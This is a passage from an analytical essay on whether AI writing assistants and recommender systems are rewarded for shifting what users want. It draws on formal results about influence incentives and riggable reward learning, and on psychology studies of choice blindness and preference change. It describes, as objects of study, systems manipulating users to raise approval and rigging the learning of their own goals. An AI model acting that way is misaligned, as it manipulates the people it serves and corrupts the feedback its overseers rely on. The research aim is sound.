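| Bob's state | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
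|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing Bob conspiracy theories both times earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximizes real-time reward is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, although he starts out strongly against it.

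Increasing the −100 penalty until it outweighs everything that follows wouldn't solve the problem, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's. Carroll and colleagues also point out that adding the scores assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

In another example, the system comes closer to making someone easier to please. A person initially rates the system 5 when it does nothing and 0 when it influences her. After being influenced, she rates the same actions 25 and 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing. Yet over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. Her more generous ratings raise the real-time reward even though the system has not served her better.

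To say when an objective favours influence, the researchers compare the system's policy with one that always does nothing. Let ξ be the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through, π₀ the policy of doing nothing, and π* any policy that is best by the objective. The objective creates an influence incentive if

P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π₀) for every π*

A system has an influence incentive when every best policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have without the system. If even one best policy leaves that development unchanged, there is no influence incentive.

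An influence incentive differs from a control incentive in two ways. First, an influence incentive includes side effects. If designers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random drafts happened to change people's wants, the system would have an influence incentive even though those wants did not affect its score. Second, a control incentive can favour keeping people as they are. If the resident is already easy to please and some drafts would make her fussier, her wants affect the score, but the best policy may be to leave them unchanged.

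Whether a policy counts as influence under this definition also depends on the baseline. The resident might end up wanting what they would have wanted if given a blank page, but not what they would have wanted if given three randomly drawn letters.

### When changing the user starts to pay

Here is an illustration with drafts, using invented numbers. A user wants distinctive letters, which are hard to write, and approves 60% of the drafts he sees. If he wanted generic letters, he would approve 95%. The assistant can bring him round by showing him bland but polished letters for two rounds, during which he approves only 30%. Counting one draft per round, leaving him alone earns 0.60H approvals over H rounds. Shifting him earns

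2 × 0.30 + (H − 2) × 0.95 = 0.95H − 1.30

| Rounds | Expected approvals if left alone | Expected approvals if shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 8.20 |

Shifting what the user wants loses the assistant 0.60 approvals over the first two rounds and gains it 0.35 in every round after that, so the gain exceeds the loss by the fourth round. An assistant that maximised total approval would therefore shift the user's preferences if it counted four rounds, but not if it counted only three.

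Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, Theorem 1 in their paper. It applies to DR-MDPs with a finite number of states and actions in which a person starts in one cognitive state, θᴬ, and can move to only one other, θᴮ. The move happens only if the system takes a particular influencing action, every action has a certain result, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run when it starts from state s and cognitive state θ:

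r̄(π, s, θ) = lim U/h as the number of steps h grows without limit

Write s₀ for the starting state, sᴮ for the state just after the influencing action, and ε for a positive number. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, sᴮ, θᴮ) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θᴬ) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

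In other words, if the system can do better per step with the changed person than it ever could with the original one, then changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. The proof uses the same comparison as the illustration. Reaching the influencing action takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along the way is a fixed amount. Spread over more steps, that loss shrinks towards zero per step, while the advantage per step stays above ε, so the total advantage over h steps eventually exceeds εh. In the illustration, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

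The result doesn't depend on how hard it is to change the user. If the attempt to shift the user in the illustration succeeded only one time in ten, and otherwise left him as he was, it would still bring the system a net gain in approval from the twentieth round onwards.

Whether the system gains depends on how long the change lasts. Suppose Bob goes back to wanting distinctive letters after a single round of generic ones. Each attempt to change him then takes three rounds and yields a reward of 1.55, compared with 1.80 for leaving him alone, so the system never gains by trying. If the change lasts two rounds, it gains slightly. Theorem 1 assumes that nobody changes back, so it doesn't cover Bob, who can. The incentive in his case comes from the particular numbers in the example.

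The reward from influencing a user can also fade, since a user might enjoy bland letters for a month and then tire of them. In another example from the paper, influence yields a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone yields 1 every time. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the changed person is worse for the system in the long run.

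The other important condition is that the changed person must be easier to satisfy. Suppose a better model raised approval of its distinctive letters from 60% to 90%. Shifting the user would then gain only 0.05 approvals per round, and it would take 27 rounds to produce a net gain. If the model wrote both kinds equally well, shifting the user would never produce one. The incentive is therefore strongest for wants that the assistant serves badly, such as an unusual style, a minority language or an opinion that rarely appears in its training data. The resident would be exposed to this incentive if the assistant wrote fluent letters in favour of the lane and clumsy ones against it.

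### Pushing what a system learns about its goal

So far, the system has aimed to collect approval, and the person's wants have changed. A related problem arises when a system is still learning its goal from people while acting on it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a system can gain by pushing the learning towards a goal that is easy to meet.

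The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so the child scores 10 if the parent names banking and only 1 if the parent names medicine. The learning process is the rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R, given a history h, which here is the question and its answer.

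A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. Formally, let μ stand for a way the world might be. There must be probabilities P(R | μ) for which

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over every possible μ

If no such probabilities exist, the process is influenceable.

After history h, the learner's uncertain goal is e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probability given h. The learning process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy, from every point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable, because the learner can push the average towards one goal by choosing what to do. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

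Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Influenceable | Riggable |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Yes | Yes |

When the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. When their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But if the answers happen to differ, the child's goal depends on which parent it asked, and no fact about the world determines which goal is right. If the child knows in advance that the parents disagree, it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

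The child would even give up points to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother lost the child one point, asking her would still bring 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 for asking the father. But judged by either career alone, asking the father would have scored one point more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, the best policy never does worse than another policy by every goal under consideration.

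An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But the program scores more by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

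The researchers also trained simple programs in a small grid with money on one square and a stethoscope on another. In one version, both parents would have said doctor. A program that asked neither of them gave each career a weight of one half. It learned to avoid both parents and go straight for the money, which earned 4.9 on this mixed goal but −0.1 on the goal the parents would have named.

A drafting assistant could do something similar if it inferred the resident's goal from her responses. Suppose it writes supporting letters more easily than opposing ones, and she would accept whichever side she saw first. If it showed her only supporting letters, she would accept them, and it would estimate that she wants supporting letters and score well against that estimate. It might also score higher by never asking which side she is on.

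Rigging can happen without any change in what the resident wants. If she opposes the lane but, because it is late, accepts a letter supporting it, the assistant's estimate of her goal shifts even though she still opposes the lane. Over time, rigging and real changes in her wants could reinforce each other, as the mistaken estimate leads the assistant to draft more supporting letters and those letters win her over.

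An undecided resident poses a harder problem. Uninfluenceable learning requires a fact about what she wants, but if her preference is constructed, it may not exist until the drafts have helped form it. The assistant then influences the preference it is supposed to learn, unless designers define her goal by something outside the exchange, such as what she would have said if nobody had switched the assistant on.

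Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They don't prove this, but it seems plausible, because the system may be able to steer any correction people can make in a direction that benefits it. Most users would want to be able to correct an assistant that had misunderstood them.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

None of these results shows that any existing assistant steers its users. They describe the policies that score best on an objective, and training doesn't always find those policies. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their own method predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes a system "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Russell's stronger claim, that social media algorithms had already learned to change people, needs evidence about those algorithms as well as an analysis of their objectives.

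Whether training encourages a system to make users easier to please depends largely on how it assigns credit. Cursor's simplified reward, for example, covers only a single step. Training on it would favour the distinctive letters in the illustration, because the bland ones would get no credit for the approvals they bring later. A draft that changes what someone wants and pleases them in the same step would still score well.

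Even with a longer horizon, the system has to try the shifting policy before training can reinforce it. If it produced bland letters at random 10% of the time, only about 1% of users would see them in both of the first two rounds. Random variation in approvals also makes the gain hard to detect. Suppose a company tried the two policies on separate groups of users whose approvals were independent from round to round. Over four rounds, shifting earns an extra 0.10 approvals per user, and the company would need about 590 people in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. Over ten rounds, the difference is 2.20, and a few people in each group would be enough. A popular assistant could easily have enough users for either test, but its training would have to follow them for long enough and link their later approvals to earlier drafts.

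A sceptic could also argue that changing what people want is slow and difficult, so a system would gain far more by learning to predict what they already want. That is plausible while its predictions are poor. Once the easy improvements in prediction have been made, changing users could account for a larger share of the remaining gains. But better predictions could also help the system satisfy fussier users, which would reduce the extra approval it could gain by making them easier to please.

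The formal models do not establish how large any of these quantities are. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system's designers know every reward function a person could have and how each one leads to the next, and their examples are deliberately simple. They say it is still an open question whether today's recommender systems discover harmful ways to influence users over the long term. Answering it for drafting assistants would take experiments on trained models and measurements of how much more approval users give after their wants have changed.

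## The view that drafts help people find out what they want

A user who wants something different after seeing drafts may have learned something. Suppose the resident reads three letters about the cycle lane, and a line about deliveries in one of them makes her realise her father's carer would have nowhere to park. She couldn't have told the assistant this at the start, because she hadn't thought of it. Her view of the lane has changed, but it would be odd to say the assistant steered her.

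Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that asking users what they want fails when they don't know yet. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral draft and suggests "a unique tone", but can't say which tone when the assistant asks. He finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After several more attempts, the drafts he has rejected help him realise that he wants an essay that is restrained but still personally revealing.

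### Criteria that people form while judging

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed something similar in nine practitioners with experience of building products on language models. A model had listed up to three well-known people or organisations in each of 100 tweets, and participants used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks on its answers. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and participants graded individual answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool then chose the checks that agreed best with those grades.

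Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant noticed that some answers gave "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether the name without the hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

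This is good evidence that people can't always specify what they want in advance, even in a narrow technical task. It is less clear that the participants were always learning what they wanted. Two of them began by rejecting any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that listed mostly proper nouns. They may have realised that their rule was too strict, or lowered their standard to what the model could produce.

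Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to the answers they saw. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work. If Shankar and colleagues are right, this fits poorly with the idea that participants were discovering their preferences, because discovered preferences should become stable with practice. But each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show what would have happened over weeks.

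Chatbot Arena provides evidence over a longer period. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share also rose among the same voters over time. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

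The researchers describe a vote with a simple rule. A voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the quality she perceives in the two answers and r is the lowest quality she will accept. She can become pickier by raising r or by noticing more faults, which lowers q_a and q_b. Harder prompts could also produce more rejections. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, although their data did not include the prompts themselves.

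These voters became harder to please as they saw more of what AI could do, whereas an assistant would win approval more easily if its users became easier to please. But the voters were comparing models from many companies, and someone who uses a single assistant may never see the better draft that would raise her standards. Chen and colleagues explain the result by adaptation, in which people judge each answer against a reference point that depends on what they happen to have seen. The result therefore doesn't show that people were discovering standards they already held.

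### Refining a goal by reacting to drafts

Kim and colleagues used the idea of discovery to train an assistant. Let Iₜ be the set of wants that a user has formed by turn t of a conversation, and R(Iₜ) the set of more specific wants that she could form next. After the assistant's response rₜ, her wants become

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {i in R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, i) = 1}

Here φ(rₜ, i) is 1 if the response asks directly about want i or includes an example that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. Someone who wants a poem about an animal might read one about a dog and realise that she wants a pet in hers. She can discover that the pet should be a cat only after that, and she can't ask for either until she has formed the want.

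The researchers had a language model play users who followed roughly this rule. The assistant earned one point for each want that a simulated user discovered, minus a penalty for long responses. Before training, the researchers instructed two models to help users discover their wants. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, and its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised Qwen's score further, to 45.2%. But the researchers designed the simulated users to be unable to describe wants they had not yet formed, which partly explains why asking open questions failed.

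The simulation also assumes that users already have wants to discover. The researchers derived each user's wants in advance from an existing text, such as a story, and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. The assistant could reveal these wants but not change them, so they were uninfluenceable in the sense that Armstrong and colleagues define. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead construct their wants during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they want. With such users, an assistant that earned a point for every new want could score well by giving people wants they would not otherwise have had.

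The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with the ordinary Qwen model, the instructed version or a trained version. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person, so the comments are more informative. Participants said the instructed model's options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own" and the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found the trained model's options overwhelming or rather standardised.

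Participants genuinely reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. Most people's wants apparently became more specific without reversing, as the discovery view predicts. But a reversal is visible only if someone has already stated a preference. If a participant had no ending in mind and adopted the one in the draft, her conversation would contain no reversal, even though her preference came from the draft.

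People can also revise a goal after seeing how a model has interpreted it. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface that tracks a user's goals and explains how the model has interpreted them. People using an ordinary interface often repeated similar prompts when they felt the model was stuck, while OnGoal's explanations often encouraged people to reconsider or revise their goals. Some people may have noticed that they had asked for the wrong thing, but others may have settled for the model's interpretation.

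People may not be able to tell whether a draft is what they wanted just by reading it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), researchers collected 182 conversations from eight people over two weeks and asked them to rate the model's responses again later. Some participants changed their ratings after running the code or trying the recipe the model had given them. The study was small, so it mainly illustrates how this can happen. The resident, too, might not know what she thinks of her letter until a neighbour asks her about it.

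### Writers who preferred the AI's paragraph

Political opinions are a harder test for this view, because people may feel that they already know what they think. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, each participant received three propositions drawn at random from 100 about British politics. Before seeing a draft, participants rated their agreement with each proposition from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words giving their own view.

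The researchers then randomly chose one of these inputs and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, also chosen at random, write another paragraph from it. After making any edits they wanted, the writers said which version they preferred for explaining their opinion to someone.

The writers preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%), preferred their own in 708, and had no preference in the other 960. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them little effort. In 1,477 of the 2,835 cases (52.1%), or about a third of all cases in the study, they said they preferred the AI version because it reflected their opinion better.

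The researchers also asked 10,017 other people to rate the paragraphs without telling them who or what had written them. To measure distortion, they compared readers' impressions of the same writer from the two versions, leaving out cases in which the writer had preferred their own version. The impressions differed on all 29 qualities measured. When AI had helped, writers seemed more extreme, 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and thought their writers were more educated and better paid.

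Writers welcomed some of these changes. When the researchers asked how far they would accept AI making their writing seem clearer, the average answer was 80.8 out of 100, compared with 35.0 for making their political views seem more extreme. Many of them had still chosen paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

### Better expression or a changed view

In 1,477 cases, writers said that the AI version reflected their opinion better. The AI version may have expressed a view they already held, or their view may have changed to fit the draft.

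Some of the findings suggest that the AI helped writers express their views better. Many writers seem to have already had a view, since their median reported confidence was 74 out of 100. The AI also changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers whose paragraphs ranked near the bottom for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. A person who knows what she thinks but writes hesitantly could reasonably feel that the AI's more confident paragraph is closer to her opinion.

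Other findings are harder to explain this way. In about a third of cases, the model received only a number showing how much the writer agreed, so it had to supply the reasons itself. Writers still preferred the AI version more than half the time. The model can't have been polishing reasons it had never seen, though it may often have guessed them, because many people give the same few arguments about a familiar issue. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate, judged against what the writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. If the drafts had simply expressed people better, readers should have understood the writers better. But a paragraph could overstate a writer's confidence and still give her reasons more clearly than she had.

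Asking for people's opinions before and after they see the draft would help to separate the two readings. Let v₀ be the resident's rating of the cycle lane before she sees a draft, v₁ her rating afterwards and d the position that the draft takes, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that

v₁ = v₀ + k(d − v₀)

where k is the share of the distance to the draft's position that she moves. If the draft only expresses her view better, k is 0 and her rating stays the same. If her view moves to fit the draft, k is above 0. Say she starts at 60 and reads a draft that takes a position of 75. She should answer 60 again if her view hasn't moved, and 63 if k is 0.2.

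Röttger and colleagues asked writers for their ratings before they wrote, but their article includes no ratings from after the editing. Even a second rating would not show that the draft changed the resident's answer, which might have changed anyway. To account for this, researchers could take people with the same first rating and randomly give some a draft at 75 and others a draft at 45. The two groups' average final ratings would differ by 6 points if k were 0.2, and would be the same if k were 0.

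Comparing different drafts would also help to identify discovery, which a before-and-after measurement alone can't do. If the resident's first rating misstated her view and the draft helped her notice, her rating would change because she had discovered a view she already held. That view should be the same whichever draft she read. Discovery alone can't easily explain why, in the 2023 co-writing experiment, people's attitudes to social media moved in opposite directions depending on which assistant they had used.

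A defender of drafts could answer that each group saw only one side's suggestions, and that a person may need to see both to find out what she thinks. If so, the gap should close once each group has worked with the other side's drafts. If the gap remained, that would suggest the first drafts had helped form people's views. The hopeful view would also then apply only to assistants that show a real variety of drafts. The resident, who saw three supporting letters, would not have had a fair chance to discover that she opposed the lane.

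### Essays that their writers did not recognise as their own

The main evidence against the view that drafts help people find out what they want is an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people wrote essays on money and happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. They classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with the model or didn't use it at all, and the rest as heavy users. The share of neutral essays was nearly 70% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, which is a relative increase, not a rise of 70 percentage points.

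Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice. The difference was much clearer for voice. Both groups reported about the same difficulty in writing, so the model had not obviously made the task feel easier. They were also about equally satisfied with their essays, so a system that recorded only satisfaction would not have detected the loss of voice.

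The researchers conclude that the model-written essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. Defenders of drafts can question this, because the listed questionnaires did not ask participants for their own answer to the essay question before they wrote. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether money leads to happiness, and some people may have reached it by reading the model's arguments for both sides. The researchers also used the language model GPT-4o to classify the essays, and it may have misclassified cautiously worded essays as neutral.

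Another weakness is that people without a firm answer may have chosen to use the model more heavily. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though the effect would probably look smaller because 12 of the 55 refused to have the model write any of their essay.

Light users resembled people who wrote alone, both in how they rated their essays and in what the essays said. A defender of the hopeful view could say that light users did what it recommends, consulting the model and then writing for themselves, while heavy users handed over the task. That is plausible, but participants chose how much to use the model, and light users may have had firmer opinions to begin with. The defence also leaves out heavy users, and an assistant that produces a whole letter from a one-line request encourages heavy use.

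The reports about voice are harder to dismiss, because they came from the writers themselves. They don't necessarily conflict with what Röttger and colleagues found. A paragraph can state someone's opinion more accurately in words she would never use, as a solicitor's letter can. But participants in the Röttger study had written their own paragraph first, so they could compare the draft with it. Heavy users in the essay experiment may have had no version of their own, and they could have noticed an unfamiliar voice more easily than an unfamiliar opinion.

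The two sides also disagree about what to judge a draft against. Abdulhai and colleagues believe a model should aim to produce text similar to what the person would have written with enough time and effort. Someone who thinks drafts help people discover what they want can't fully accept that standard, because the resident might have spent all evening on her letter alone and never thought of the carer's parking space.

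## Whether the shifts last and whether they are changes in wants

The co-writing experiments measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two surveys weeks apart, but the gap came before the writing task, so it improves the baseline without showing how long the shift lasted. None of these researchers tracked people's later choices.

A sceptic can explain the results without supposing that anyone's wants changed. Just after writing, people still have one side's reasons in mind, but they may forget them within days. They may also want their survey answers to match their posts. Both effects should be largest on subjects people rarely think about. Political loyalties, by contrast, can be very stable. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a study by Sears and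 Funk in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades.

If the sceptic is right, the resident who sends a letter supporting the cycle lane will rate it higher that evening, be undecided again a week later, and vote as she would have anyway. Psychologists have tested similar predictions for decades, mostly without AI, by studying what happens to people's preferences after they choose something.

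### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced what is now called the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, and researchers call the total change the spread. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, in this case the discomfort of having turned down something attractive.

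Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives extra information about what someone liked all along. Suppose the resident gives letters A and B the same rating, although she likes A slightly better. She will probably choose A, and when she rates them again, A will probably get the higher rating even though her preference hasn't changed.

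A simple case shows the size of the problem. Let s be 1 if she chooses A and −1 if she chooses B, and let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which she rates A above B before and after choosing. The spread is s(D₂ − D₁). Her first ratings were equal, so D₁ is 0. Suppose that she truly likes A more than B by a fixed amount δ, that she chooses A with probability p, and that the errors in her second ratings average zero whichever letter she chooses. Then

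E[s(D₂ − D₁)] = (2p − 1)δ

If δ is 0.8 points and she chooses A 90% of the time, the expected spread is 0.64 points, although her preference has not changed. Chen and Risen's theorem covers more than this case. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered.

The objection also has experimental support. Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before ranking them again, and the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other students made that choice only after the second ranking, so it couldn't have caused the 1.75 places by which their prints had already moved apart.

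This shows that the traditional measure is unreliable, not that choosing has no effect. The gap between the two groups was 0.45 places, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect of more than one place. Chen and Risen accept that choices may change preferences as well as reveal them.

Researchers have since redesigned the experiment to remove the flaw, for example by comparing people who chose before the second rating with people who chose after it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. The average effect was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that selective publication had produced it. The assistants in the 2023 co-writing experiment moved survey answers by about 0.2, although the two figures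 come from different kinds of measurement. Some researchers remain unconvinced. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes an experiment that required participants to compare the items directly and produced no evidence of a change. Even so, given the 43 studies, it now seems likely that choosing between similar options does change how much people like them.

The change may last. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate 80 holiday destinations, choose between pairs, and rate the destinations again a few minutes later and about three years later. When people had chosen between two destinations they rated equally, they still rated the one they picked higher after three years. Choices made for them by a computer had no such effect. But only 9 of the 19 people who made their own choices returned for the three-year follow-up,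 and the holidays were hypothetical. Sharot and colleagues also cite a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci, in which experience of the chosen option reduced people's inflated opinion of it. The resident might similarly come to like the lane less after living beside it for a month.

The free-choice experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about drafts, because the resident chose among three letters that all supported the lane. Choosing the friendliest letter might make her like it more and the other two less, but she never chose the lane over the parking. The letter can change her view of the lane only if she treats its position as her own.

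### Defending a choice one did not make

People sometimes accept and defend a position they never took. In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with an option they rejected, and the person often doesn't notice.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants also explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected about a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said only at the end that something had seemed strange. For the rest, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down.

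When participants later chose between the same pairs again, they picked their original face in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. Since the experimenters had distributed the swaps at random, the participants' existing tastes can't explain the gap, which answers Chen and Risen's objection. Greater familiarity with the rejected face doesn't explain it either. In a second experiment, people who looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people's belief that they made a choice can change their preference, even when they made the opposite choice.

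These were later choices, which the co-writing experiments did not measure, but people made them in the same session and had nothing to gain or lose. Strandberg and colleagues tested more consequential opinions after a longer delay. They asked 140 people at Lund University in Sweden to rate 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100, such as free homework help for every elementary school pupil. A tablet then displayed four of each person's answers, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read the answers out and confirm them, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they let about half of the altered ones stand. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 more people.

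The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's first answer.

| | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% |
| First experiment, unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |
| Second experiment, altered answers that people accepted | 67% | 47% |
| Second experiment, unaltered answers | 13% | 17% |

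People who accepted an altered answer had been less confident of the original, so they were not a random group. Because the software chose at random which answers to alter, a fairer comparison also includes the altered answers that people corrected. On that comparison, altering an answer in the first experiment shifted the later rating by 12.8 points after a few minutes and 4.6 points after a week. In the second, the shifts were 12.1 and 7.3 points. About a third of the effect therefore remained after a week in the first experiment, and about three-fifths in the second.

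Giving reasons made the shift larger. Across both experiments, after a few minutes, people who accepted an altered answer and only confirmed it had moved by about 20 points, while those who also explained it had moved by about 30. A week later, the figures were about 10 and 20, so the extra shift from giving reasons had hardly faded. How long people talked made no clear difference. This matters for drafts because users often add their own reasons. The resident's sentence about her children may do more to settle her opinion than the paragraphs she left unchanged.

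Even people who corrected an altered answer had moved further towards it if they took longer over it. They may have been persuaded while deciding, or taken longer because they were already unsure. The same may be true of the resident who rejects all three drafts after reading them carefully.

Other results give weaker support for lasting change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used faces and, according to Strandberg and colleagues, found a change in preference shortly after the swap but none a week later. The task may explain the difference, since people can build an argument about schools more easily than about a stranger's face. Effects on voting are also inconsistent. In a large experiment in Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political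 decisions*, altered people's answers to political statements and saw no change in how they intended to vote, although researchers in Sweden had seen one. The Argentine participants were also less confident in answers that had been altered without their noticing, as if they partly sensed that something was wrong. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

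### How an accepted draft differs from a swapped answer

An accepted draft is like a swapped answer in that someone endorses a statement she did not produce. She may sincerely regard it as her own view, as many writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues did. She can also change it, as Strandberg's participants could, which is why the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control.

But Strandberg's participants were deceived into thinking they had already taken the position on the screen, so they only had to trust the record to accept it. The resident knows that software wrote the letter. If she later wonders why she supports the lane, she can remember that and discount the letter, so an accepted draft should have less influence than a false record.

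Other differences should make the draft more powerful. The resident actually chose the letter, edited it and sent it to the council under her own name, which commits her more than reading a number aloud. She also had no settled view for the draft to contradict, whereas the altered answers contradicted what people had said minutes earlier. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Higgins, Rhodewalt and Zanna in which people acted against their attitudes and the resulting attitude change lasted two weeks. That experiment is probably more like sending a letter one half disagrees with than the card-trick studies are.

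Because some differences suggest a larger effect and others a smaller one, the shifts of 5 to 7 points in Strandberg's experiments can't tell us how large the shifts from drafts would be. But they make it implausible that every shift of this kind disappears by the next morning. People may have remembered the altered answer a week later and repeated it to be consistent, in which case the effect on their answers lasted but the effect on their wants did not.

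### Meeting the same slant many times

Fading matters less to someone who uses an assistant every week, since each new draft can renew the shift before the last one has worn off. Suppose every weekly draft moves her by an amount a, and a share r of any existing shift survives until the following week. Just after each draft, her total shift S approaches the value at which S = a + rS, so

S = a / (1 − r)

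The total settles at about 1.6 times the effect of a single draft if r is 0.36, as in Strandberg's first experiment, and at 2.5 times if r is 0.60, as in the second. Nobody has shown that drafts behave this regularly, and the tenth letter about a cycle lane may well have less effect than the first. But on these assumptions, a regular user would return to her starting point only after she stopped using the assistant.

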